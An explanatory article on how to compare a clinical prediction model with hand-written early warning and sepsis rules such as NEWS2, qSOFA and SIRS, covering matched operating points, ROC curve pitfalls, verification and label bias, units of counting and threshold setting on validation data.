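# Comparing a Learned Classifier with Hand-Written Clinical Rules at Matched Sensitivity or Specificity

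## Rules, classifiers and operating points

A clinical rule is a fixed set of criteria or points, written by people, with a stated cut-off for flagging a patient for closer attention. Hospitals rely on such rules to catch patients whose condition is getting worse. A machine-learning classifier, or model, can do the same job. An algorithm learns from the records of past patients to give each new patient a score, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff should go to the bedside.

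A hospital considering replacing its rule with a model wants to know which performs better on its own patients. Both miss some cases and raise some false alarms, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The comparison is difficult because the rule has a fixed balance between the two errors, while the model can be adjusted to almost any balance.

### Clinical rules in use

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version, NEWS2. Staff record six vital signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each sign scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. OxSTaR's *National early warning score (Adult patients) observation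 and escalation charts* (2025) reproduce the scoring bands. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores 0, 21 to 24 scores 2, and 25 or more scores 3. So a patient on oxygen who breathes 22 times a minute, with a saturation of 95% and everything else normal, scores 2 for the oxygen, 2 for the breathing rate and 1 for the saturation, a total of 5.

A total NEWS score of 5 is the usual trigger for an urgent review, though a score of 3 on any single sign also prompts one. A total of 7 calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse, at a total of 5 or more, to inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and check the patient at least once an hour. A false alarm takes up staff time with all of these steps.

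The triggers are fixed deliberately, because hospitals used different scores before NEWS and staff who changed hospitals had to learn a new one. The Royal College of Physicians therefore asks hospitals that automate NEWS not to change its scoring or alert thresholds. In a comparison, NEWS with a trigger of 5 and NEWS with a trigger of 7 count as two different rules.

Two simpler rules screen for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. The older rule uses the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which *Head-to-head comparison of qSOFA and SIRS criteria* lists as more than 20 breaths a minute, a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, and a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre. A patient who meets at least two of the four criteria screens positive. The newer rule, the quick Sequential Organ Failure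 Assessment (qSOFA), needs no laboratory result. It gives one point each for altered mental state, a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and 22 or more breaths a minute, and the usual threshold for a positive screen is 2 points.

A low qSOFA score is not very reassuring. *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata* reports that 7% of emergency patients with suspected infection and a score below 2 later developed sepsis. This is partly because of qSOFA's original purpose. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline, that the experts who introduced qSOFA had identified it as a predictor of death or a long stay in intensive care among patients with known or suspected infection, and that no analysis at the time supported its use as a screen. The guideline now recommends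 NEWS, SIRS and similar scores over qSOFA for hospitals that rely on a single screening tool.

### The two-by-two table

Every measure in this kind of comparison comes from one small table. Take an invented hospital that assesses 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the condition that staff are looking for. Its rule sorts them like this:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
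| Rule flags the patient | 400 (true positives) | 2,850 (false positives) | 3,250 |
| Rule does not flag the patient | 100 (false negatives) | 6,650 (true negatives) | 6,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the rule does not flag, here 6,650 of 9,500, or 70%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 30%. Sensitivity and specificity together make up the rule's operating point.

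Staff who answer the alarms tend to notice the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. At the invented hospital, it is 400 of 3,250, or 12.3%. Its reciprocal, about eight, is the number of flagged patients staff must see to find one case. *Rethinking PICO in the Machine Learning Era*, a guide for clinicians who read machine-learning papers, calls this the number needed to screen.

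PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When a condition is rare, most people assessed don't have it, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false positives. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6% for sepsis, but a PPV of only 6.5%, or about 15 flagged patients for each case. These figures imply that fewer than 2% of the records belonged to patients with sepsis. At a prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 17%.

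A rule's operating point also depends on the patients it is applied to. In the ambulance records, qSOFA had a sensitivity of 23.1%. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings*, which pools 22 studies and 24,618 patients from low- and middle-income countries, reports a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 83% for the same criteria, with wide variation between studies. A published operating point is therefore a poor estimate of the rule's performance on the patients used to test the model.

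### From a score to a flag

A predictive model usually estimates each patient's probability of having or developing a condition, and patients at or above a chosen threshold become candidates for some action (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). *Rethinking PICO in the Machine Learning Era* gives an example of three patients with estimated sepsis probabilities of 70%, 63% and 15%. With the same model and patients, a threshold of 50% flags two of them and a threshold of 80% flags none.

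Write Y for the score, c for the threshold and D for the condition (1 if present, 0 if absent). Sensitivity and specificity then become functions of the threshold:

Sens(c) = Pr(Y ≥ c | D = 1) and Spec(c) = Pr(Y < c | D = 0)

Lowering c can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays level while specificity falls or stays level. The textbook chapter *Continuous diagnostic tests* works this through for a single laboratory measurement, the activity of one gene in 30 ovarian cancers and 23 healthy ovaries. Counting the tissues flagged at a few of its cut-offs shows the trade:

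| Cut-off | Cancers flagged (of 30) | Healthy ovaries flagged (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 24 | 7 |
| 0.57 | 28 | 18 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. Flagging patients at random gives a point on the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect classifier would reach the top left.

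A rule with a fixed cut-off is a single point on this plot. The invented hospital's rule has a false-positive rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 80%. If the model's curve passes above and to the left of that point, then at some threshold the model finds more cases than the rule and raises fewer false alarms. If the curve passes below and to the right, the model does worse than the rule on one measure whenever it matches the rule on the other.

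### Why the area under the curve does not settle the matter

Papers about models usually lead with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC in every evaluation because it describes how well a model's scores separate the two groups. They reject the criticism that it is misleading for rare conditions, but add that no AUROC value makes a model "useful". Their defence seems right, but the hospital needs to know how the model performs near one particular operating point, which AUROC does not measure.

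A yes-or-no rule has only one operating point, so it has no proper ROC curve. Software will still draw one by joining that point to two corners of the plot with straight lines. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* lists this single-bend curve as an error when the underlying test has many possible values. The area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which for the invented rule is (0.80 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The gene measurement has an area of 0.81, but at a cut-off of 0.67 its sensitivity is 80.0% and its specificity is 69.6%, almost the same as the rule's. The 0.06 difference in area comes entirely from cut-offs at which the rule does not operate, so a test with that curve would give the hospital no gain in specificity at its current sensitivity.

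This problem can be hard to see in published figures. Prescott and colleagues report an area of 0.77 for NEWS2 in the ambulance records. Their sensitivity and specificity also average 0.77, which is the area a single trigger would give. That may be a coincidence, or the reported area may describe a single trigger. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by treating every possible NEWS total as a cut-off and tracing a full curve. The areas are then comparable, but a ward that calls for urgent review at 5 still gets the sensitivity and specificity of one point on that curve.

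Comparing two complete curves by the area under them can also mislead. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two curves with identical areas. With the false-positive rate held under 10%, one reaches a sensitivity of 80% and the other only 50%. In the invented hospital, the first would find 400 cases and the second 250, each with at most 950 false alarms.

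*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues from decision theory that a user should pick the threshold with the best expected consequences, and that the rest of the curve then has no bearing on the outcome. The exception is a model whose curve lies wholly above another's, which is the better choice however false positives and false negatives are weighted. When comparing a classifier with a rule, the nearest equivalent is to check whether the classifier's curve passes above or below the rule's point.

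### The trap in an unmatched comparison

Suppose a developer offers the invented hospital a model with the threshold already set. On the same 10,000 patients, the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 88%.

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 400 | 100 | 2,850 | 12.3% |
| Model at its developers' threshold | 350 | 150 | 1,140 | 23.5% |

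The model raises 60% fewer false alarms than the hand-written rules and has nearly double their PPV, but it also misses 50 more patients who have the condition.

Any system can reduce its alarms by detecting fewer cases. If staff ignored a random 60% of the rule's flags, false alarms would fall from 2,850 to 1,140, the same as with the model, but staff would find only about 160 cases. Raising a NEWS trigger from 5 to 7 also reduces both alarms and detections, though it drops lower-scoring patients rather than a random selection. The model does far better than ignoring flags at random, so its scores clearly carry information. But the 60% reduction in false alarms reflects both the model's ability to tell patients apart and its developers' decision to accept more missed cases, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. A similar problem can arise when a developer sets a low threshold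 and advertises the extra cases found without mentioning the extra alarms.

Someone could still prefer the model as it stands. It avoids 1,710 false alarms but misses 50 more cases, which is about 34 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a mild condition with an expensive work-up. The judgment depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, a weighting that the net benefit measure includes. Whether the model is better than the rule at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it is a separate question, and it can be answered without that weighting if the two are compared at the same sensitivity or specificity.

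Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, compares a model for cardiac intensive care with NEWS and the Modified Early Warning Score at equal sensitivity, arguing that claims about alert burden mean little otherwise. The model raised between 39% and 64% fewer alerts than the two scores. Boulanger cautions that both scores were made for general wards, where most patients are stable, and that in this cohort they separated patients little better than chance (NEWS had an AUROC of 0.590). Matching sensitivity dealt with the difference in thresholds, but not with the use of the scores outside their intended setting.

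To match the two, the hospital adjusts the model's threshold until its sensitivity or specificity equals the rule's, then compares the other measure. At matched sensitivity (80%), both find 400 cases, and the hospital compares the model's false alarms with the rule's 2,850. At matched specificity (70%), both raise 2,850 false alarms, and the hospital compares the number of cases the model finds with the rule's 400.

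## Choosing the rule, patients, outcome and unit of counting

Before setting the model's threshold, the hospital must decide which version of the rule to test, which patients to include, how to define the condition, and whether to count patients, alerts or single sets of vital signs. Each decision changes the rule's operating point, and therefore the sensitivity or specificity that the model has to match. A poor decision can also give one system an advantage that matching does not remove.

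### The rule

Researchers can test the rule as published, the rule as staff apply it, or a re-tuned rule that keeps the published criteria but has new cut-offs chosen using the model's training data.

A computer can apply the published rule to stored records without arithmetic mistakes, while staff using a paper chart are less accurate. Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 surgical patients at a British hospital. Incomplete sets were about twice as likely as complete ones to contain readings that should have raised an alert (15.1% against 7.6%), and staff were less likely to score those alerts correctly.

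The difference between automated and hand scoring affects what a hospital gains by buying a model. Suppose the invented hospital's rule finds 400 of the 500 cases when a computer applies it, but only 360 when nurses add up the points by hand. A model with a sensitivity of 80% would find 40 more cases than the nurses do, but the hospital could get the same increase by automating the rule it already has. A study that compares a model with hand-scored charts therefore needs to include the automated rule as a second comparison.

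Developers fit a model to particular patients, while the rule's cut-offs come from elsewhere, so part of the model's lead may also come from the fitting. Re-tuning the rule's cut-offs on the same patients would let it share that advantage.

The rule should also be designed for the task. qSOFA wasn't designed for screening, so it is a weak comparator for a model that screens for sepsis. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues, 2021) applies the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a general-ward score, to emergency calls in intensive care, but only to demonstrate evaluation methods. A reader can check for this mismatch by looking up the patients and outcome the rule was designed for.

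A paper's description of a rule is sometimes inconsistent with its results. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) compared a model, BiAlert, with several rules at a Spanish hospital. The best rule combined qSOFA with Sepsis-2, an older definition of sepsis that requires two SIRS criteria plus infection. According to the methods section, a patient had to satisfy both parts. Adding a requirement can only remove flags, so the combination can't be more sensitive than Sepsis-2 alone. But the combination had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 73%, compared with 88% and 77% for Sepsis-2 alone. Those figures fit a rule that flags patients who satisfy either part. BiAlert also had a sensitivity of 93%, so it happens to be matched with the rule, but a hospital that programmed the rule from the written description would get a different operating point.

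Missing values need the same scrutiny. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) reviewed 48 studies of early warning scores. Of these, 19 excluded missing values, 15 filled them in, 4 did both, and 10 gave no method. Exclusion can remove patients with and without the outcome at different rates. Gadhoumi and colleagues left out 9.5% of the patients who had an emergency but 0.2% of the others, because a vital sign was missing throughout or the recording was too short.

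Replacing a missing measurement with a normal value tends to hurt the rule's performance. A patient who breathes 26 times a minute gets 3 NEWS points if a nurse records the rate, but none if it is left blank and the computer treats it as normal. That can lower a total of 5 to 2, so the rule no longer flags the patient. A model may benefit from missing values. Borges-Sa and colleagues let their main algorithms use missingness as information. In their data, 39.9% of septic episodes had a result for procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, compared with 0.8% of other episodes. A model can use the existence of that result as a sign that a doctor already suspected infection.

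A rule also depends on when its score is calculated. With the trigger held at 4, Gadhoumi and colleagues counted 0.19 false alarms per patient-hour when they recalculated MEWS at every new reading. Using the median reading in each two-hour block cut this to 0.05 but also lowered sensitivity. If a paper reports only "MEWS of 4 or more", readers can't tell which of these rules the model was compared with.

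### The patients

Researchers should run both systems on the same patients, using information available at the same points in their care. *Quick sequential organ failure assessment versus systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria* faults earlier comparisons of qSOFA and SIRS for using the worst values from a patient's whole emergency department stay. A nurse at triage would not have most of those readings yet. If a rule gets the worst values and a model gets only the triage values, the rule has an unfair advantage.

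The time window can also differ between patients with and without the condition. Borges-Sa and colleagues used the 48 hours before experts confirmed the diagnosis for septic episodes, and the first 48 hours of the episode for the rest, to avoid picking a quiet period just before discharge. That reason is sensible, but it meant some septic patients were further into their stay than the patients they were compared with. Of the model's 230 variables, 168 came from free-text notes, which could reveal far more about how long someone had been in hospital than the vital signs in qSOFA do.

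The most serious problem in choosing patients is verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test and the decision to test them depends on the signs under study. This can happen with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The definitive test is a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye, so doctors use rules such as the Wells score and the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) to help decide who can safely go without one.

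In an invented group of 1,000 patients with suspected embolism, 100 have a clot. A rule flags 90 of those 100 and 360 of the 900 without a clot. Doctors scan all 450 flagged patients, plus 50 others who worry them for other reasons, and find clots in 5 of the 50. A model is exactly as accurate as the rule across all 1,000 patients, but its mistakes are unrelated to the rule's.

| | All 1,000 patients | The 500 scanned patients |
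|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 100 | 95 |
| Rule: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 60% | 95%, 11% |
| Model: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% |

The rule correctly cleared 540 patients, but 495 of them never had a scan, so a study of scanned patients leaves out most of the rule's successes. In such a study, the model appears to have more than five times the rule's specificity, even though the two are equally accurate. Lowering the model's threshold to match the rule's 95% sensitivity would close only part of that gap. Real models share many inputs with the rules, which would usually reduce the distortion.

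*Development and Performance of the Pulmonary Embolism Result Forecast Model (PERFORM)* (Banerjee, Sofela and colleagues, 2019) compares two models with Wells, PERC and the revised Geneva score in 201 outpatients at Stanford and Duke, all of whom had a CT scan. The better model had an AUROC of 0.81 at both hospitals, while the rules ranged from 0.47 to 0.60. The revised Geneva score had reached 0.74 when its developers first tested it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rules' poor results to the selection of patients already referred for CT. Few clinicians apply these scores consistently, so doctors probably selected patients mostly by their own judgment, but they weigh many of the same signs that the scores use.

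Banerjee and colleagues designed the model to run after a doctor has considered the rules and ordered a scan, so scanned patients are the right group for testing that use. The results are some evidence that the model could help cancel unnecessary scans, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could replace Wells or PERC at the earlier step. A weakness in the scoring is that the radiologist who settled disagreements over the scan labels also worked out the rule scores from the records. Some criteria in these rules are subjective, and knowing a scan result could influence how they are scored, so separate people should do the two jobs.

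A reader can usually spot verification bias in the description of who entered the study. If every patient had the definitive test, the reader can then check how doctors chose those patients. Researchers can avoid the bias by including patients who were not scanned and following them for a few months to see whether a clot is found.

### The outcome

Researchers also need a definition of the condition that doesn't depend on either system. Many rules share criteria with the definitions used to label patients, which can make them look better than they are.

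Suppose experts review a set of records and find 100 patients with sepsis, 80 of whom meet at least two SIRS criteria. SIRS has a sensitivity of 80%. A model flags 73 of those 80 patients and 12 of the other 20, so its sensitivity is 85%. If the researchers had instead defined sepsis as infection plus at least two SIRS criteria, the other 20 patients would no longer count as cases, and the model's 12 flags among them would become false alarms. SIRS would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the model's would be 73 of 80, or 91%.

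Borges-Sa and colleagues used a label of this kind, requiring SIRS criteria plus organ dysfunction. Their Sepsis-2 rule still reached only 88%, presumably because the stored data didn't capture everything the experts saw at the bedside. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial model, on a label that required a rise of at least 2 points in qSOFA. They didn't compare the model with a rule, but this label would give qSOFA a large advantage if it were added to the study.

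The choice of definition affects a model's measured performance even when no rule is involved. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored a single model on 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC was highest under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, which includes SIRS criteria. The model's developers had trained it on a different definition. A gap between a model and a rule could change just as much, so a careful study reports the comparison under more than one definition, including one without the rule's criteria.

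Labels can favour the model as well. Billing codes can do this because hospitals may assign them long after a patient has gone home. *Rethinking PICO in the Machine Learning Era* warns that a model trained with these codes as inputs will look accurate in testing and then do worse on the ward, where the codes don't exist yet. The codes also make poor labels, because explicit sepsis codes pick up only 30% to 50% of cases.

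A less obvious version occurs when a model uses doctors' orders as inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. The model can then flag the patient "before" sepsis begins, though it has only picked up the doctor's suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, using the first version of the Epic model.

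| Alerts counted | Septic stays flagged, per 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any time up to discharge | 79 | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 38 | 0.62 |
| Before any sign that clinicians had started treatment or testing | 20 | 0.47 |

The model was no better than chance by the last measure. A rule made only of vital signs can't use a doctor's orders, so counting late alerts gives the model an advantage that does little for patients.

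The second version of the Epic model performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, which fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the definition used in training when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The result evidently depends on which order researchers treat as the first sign of suspicion, so they should check several.

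The official time of onset can be late, too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. Most studies count a flag 3 hours before that onset as an early warning, but it would reach these clinicians 4 hours after they wanted to start treatment.

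Treatment can also change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, and a rule already in use on the ward flags 80 of them. Staff respond and prevent the deterioration in 20 of those 80. The records then show 80 patients who deteriorated, 60 of whom were flagged. The 20 flags that led to successful treatment count as false alarms, and the rule's sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 80%.

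A model that runs silently, with its scores hidden from staff, might also flag 80% of these patients, whether or not the rule flags them. It would then flag 64 of the 80 who deteriorated, so its measured sensitivity would still be 80%. The rule now looks less sensitive than an equally good model because the rule helped patients. Dutta and colleagues ran their model silently, which stops its own alerts from affecting the results, but not those from a rule already in use.

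Fang and colleagues excluded prospective studies in which a score was already guiding care. Old records from a hospital that used the score can have the same problem, so readers should check whether the score was in use when the hospital collected the data. A broader outcome that also counts urgent treatment can recover some of the prevented events, but it will also include some unnecessary treatment. Another option is to weight patients by their estimated chance of being treated, as a Danish study discussed later does.

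### The unit of counting and the time window

Early warning systems score the same patient many times, so researchers must decide what counts as one success or one failure. In the review by Fang and colleagues, 34 of the 48 studies counted whole stays, 12 counted each set of observations separately, and 2 did both. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, which compares a model with NEWS, uses typical definitions. At the observation level, a score is correct if it is high and an event follows within 24 hours. At the stay level, only the highest score before the event matters.

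An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Nurses take a set of vital signs every four hours. Patients A, B and C each have six sets taken before they deteriorate, 24 hours after admission. The system flags A at the last four sets (16, 12, 8 and 4 hours before deterioration), flags B once (20 hours before) and never flags C.

| Unit | Flags that count | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Within 24 hours of the event | 5 of 18 (28%) |
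| Observation | Within 12 hours | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Stay | Within 24 hours | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Stay | Within 12 hours | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Stay, with 24 hours of silence after each alert | Within 12 hours | 0 of 3 (0%) |

Specificity also changes with the unit of counting. Two more patients, D and E, go home after 30 sets of vital signs each, and the system flags D three times. Specificity is 57 of 60 (95%) when counted by observation but 1 of 2 (50%) when counted by stay.

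Shortening the window raised sensitivity when counted by observation and lowered it when counted by stay. Patients tend to look sicker as the event approaches, so dropping the earlier observations leaves a larger share of abnormal ones. A stay counts as detected if any observation in the window is flagged, and a shorter window gives fewer chances for that. The first effect appears in real data from patients after heart surgery. *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* reports that a NEWS trigger of 5 had a sensitivity of 48% with a 6-hour window and 40% with a 24-hour window, at the same specificity of 92%.

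The last row of the table shows the effect of silencing, which hospitals use to spare staff from repeat alerts. Patient A's first alert came 16 hours before the event, too early to count under a 12-hour window, and it silenced the three that would have counted. Tuttle and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real hospital. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the Epic model's AUROC for single predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, better-timed alerts. If the hospital plans to silence repeat alerts, researchers should silence them in the same way for both systems.

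Windows also have to be the same length for patients with and without the event. Tuttle and colleagues first analysed their data by stay, using the highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis for septic patients and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 8 hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the analysis by stay is biased in the model's favour, partly because patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours and so had little time to trigger a false alert.

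The bias can reverse when those patients stay longer. In Gadhoumi and colleagues' intensive care data, patients without an emergency had a median stay of 161 hours. When they counted by stay, MEWS had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 77%. When they instead gave every patient a 12-hour window, placed at random for those without an emergency, sensitivity fell to 87% and the false-positive rate to 30%. The size of the effect also varies. For the locally trained Epic model, Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 by visit and 0.84 by prediction, a much smaller drop than Tuttle and colleagues found for the standard version.

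The window needs a late limit as well as an early one, since an alert a few minutes before a cardiac arrest leaves no time to act. Gadhoumi and colleagues therefore require a minimum lead time before the event and don't count an alert as a correct prediction if it comes later than that. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* ignores scores from the last 30 minutes before the event.

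The unit of counting also affects prevalence, and therefore PPV. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put the rate of deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. At a prevalence of 2%, the PPV of the invented hospital's rule would fall from 12.3% to 5.2%.

The best unit of counting depends on the purpose. A patient needs only one timely alert to be helped, which is a reason to count sensitivity by event. Staff have to answer every alert, so false alarms per patient-day describe their workload better than the share of stays with at least one false alarm. Researchers should fix their units before matching, because the unit changes which threshold counts as a match. For example, a rule that keeps flagging the same patients and a model that flags each patient once could have the same sensitivity by stay but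 very different sensitivities by observation.

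## Matching the model's threshold to the rule

Once the hospital has decided on the rule, the patients, the outcome and the unit of counting, it can set the model's threshold. It needs two groups of patients that the developers did not use to train the model. The hospital chooses the threshold on one group, the validation data, and does not use the other, the test data, until the threshold is final.

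1. Apply the rule to the validation data and work out its operating point, its PPV and the number of patients it flags.
2. Choose which of those values the model has to share, before looking at the model's results.
3. Find the threshold that gives the model that value on the validation data.
4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Apply both systems to the test data and report the sensitivity and specificity of each, so that readers can see how close the match came out.

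In step 3, researchers set the threshold by ranking patients by the model's score. To match sensitivity, they rank the validation patients who have the condition. If the rule finds 80 of 100 such patients, the threshold is the 80th-highest score. To match specificity, they rank the patients without the condition. If the rule wrongly flags 30% of them, the threshold is the lowest score in the top 30%. To match the number flagged, they rank everyone. This doesn't require knowing who has the condition, so a hospital could use last month's admissions.

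The training data are unsuitable for setting the threshold. A flexible model tends to give higher scores to the cases it was trained on than to new cases, so a threshold set on the training data is usually too high and misses more new cases than intended.

Even with good validation data, the match on the test data is rarely exact. In the invented example, the frozen threshold gives the model a sensitivity of exactly 80% and a specificity of 82% on the 10,000 patients. If the sensitivity had been 77%, the specificity would have been about 84%, but the extra 2 points would have come from missing more cases. If a paper reported only "84% at matched sensitivity", readers could not tell that this was the reason for the higher specificity.

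### Why the threshold should not come from the test data

Choosing the model's threshold on the test data instead of the validation data can make the match perfect, but the result then describes only how the two systems compare on those patients. It doesn't show what would happen if a hospital fixed that threshold and used it on the next patients, because the researchers needed to know the test patients' outcomes to find it.

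Suppose the test data contain only 50 cases and the rule finds 40. The matching threshold is the 40th-highest score among those 50 patients, and a different 50 would have given a different threshold. With so few cases, chance typically moves a sensitivity of 80% by about 6 points in either direction. On the invented model's curve, a 6-point change in sensitivity changes specificity by 4 to 7 points, a large part of the 12-point gain. With 500 cases, chance typically moves sensitivity by less than 2 points. A threshold taken from separate validation data is uncertain too, and the statistical test has to allow for that, as the next section explains.

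Using the test data also lets researchers try several matches and report the most favorable one. Writing down the choice at step 2 prevents this.

### Which value to hold fixed

The invented model has false-positive rates of 12%, 18%, 30% and 40% at four of its thresholds, with sensitivities of 70%, 80%, 90% and 94%. The developers chose the threshold with the 12% rate. The rule has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. The model has a specificity of 82% when its sensitivity matches the rule's, and a sensitivity of 90% when its specificity does. The table adds two other matches that fall between the four points, calculated by assuming that the curve is straight there.

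| Value the model shares with the rule | Cases found | False alarms | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The rule itself) | 400 | 2,850 | 3,250 |
| Sensitivity, 80% | 400 | 1,710 | 2,110 |
| Number flagged, 3,250 | 448 | 2,802 | 3,250 |
| Specificity, 70% | 450 | 2,850 | 3,300 |
| PPV, 12.3% | 459 | 3,269 | 3,728 |

The hospital should fix sensitivity when missed cases are the main worry. For instance, if a rule decides who can safely skip a scan, doctors may refuse any replacement that misses more patients, however many scans it saves. Fixing specificity suits a ward that already gets as many false alarms as it can tolerate and wants to find more cases without adding to them.

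Fixing the number flagged makes sense when staff or equipment set the limit, such as a team that can see 30 patients a shift or a scanner with a fixed number of appointments. With a prevalence of p, the share of patients flagged is

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

At a prevalence of 5%, the false-positive rate has 19 times the weight of sensitivity in determining the number flagged, so matching on the number flagged is almost the same as matching on specificity. In the table, the two matches differ by only 2 cases. The difference is larger when the condition is common.

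Matching on PPV makes sense when staff will answer alarms only if enough of them are real. For a given group of patients, PPV depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate, which is 80 ÷ 30, or 2.67, for the invented rule. The model has the same ratio at a sensitivity of 92% and a false-positive rate of 34%. Its alarms are as likely to be real as the rule's, but it raises 478 more of them, of which 419 are false. A PPV match therefore can't show that staff could handle the number of alarms the model raises.

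A hospital doesn't have to run the model at any of these thresholds. Halfway between the matched-sensitivity and matched-specificity points, the model would find 425 cases with 2,280 false alarms, which is more cases and fewer false alarms than the rule. Halpern, Albert and colleagues, in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, similarly object to comparisons at a fixed false-positive rate because two tests often have their best settings at different rates. They compared two ultrasound measurements for finding narrowed kidney arteries. Under one weighting of the two kinds of error, the weaker measurement did best at a false-positive rate of 34%, with a sensitivity of 77%, and the stronger did best at 12%, with a sensitivity of 85%.

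The objection is sound if the aim is to choose a threshold for clinical use. It is weaker if the hospital only wants to know which system separates patients better. The rule's operating point is then a sensible place to compare them, even if the hospital later runs the model at a different threshold.

### Scores that cannot match exactly

A model that gives almost every patient a different score can come very close to any target sensitivity or specificity. Scores in whole points and simple models that give many patients the same score can't always do this. When one system produces more distinct scores than the other, researchers should move that system's threshold.

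If the model and the rule are both coarse, the easiest solution is to take the nearest available value and report the difference. HealthDay's *30 year smoking duration based criteria could increase lung cancer screening* describes such a study of 105,261 adults who had smoked. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2021 criteria made 24.0% of them eligible for lung screening. The researchers looked for a simpler criterion based only on years of smoking, and the closest was 30 years, which made 27.5% eligible. That is about 15% more people, so the simpler criterion should find more cancers even if it is no better at identifying people at risk.

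A stricter approach uses the nearest threshold on the side that makes the comparison harder for the model. When matching sensitivity, the model must find at least as many cases as the rule, so any gain in specificity can't come from missing more cases than the rule does. But large gaps between thresholds can hide a real gain. Suppose the invented model had only its four thresholds and the hospital could not flag more than 3,250 patients. The model would then have to use the threshold that flags 2,110 patients and finds 400 cases, the same number of cases as the rule.

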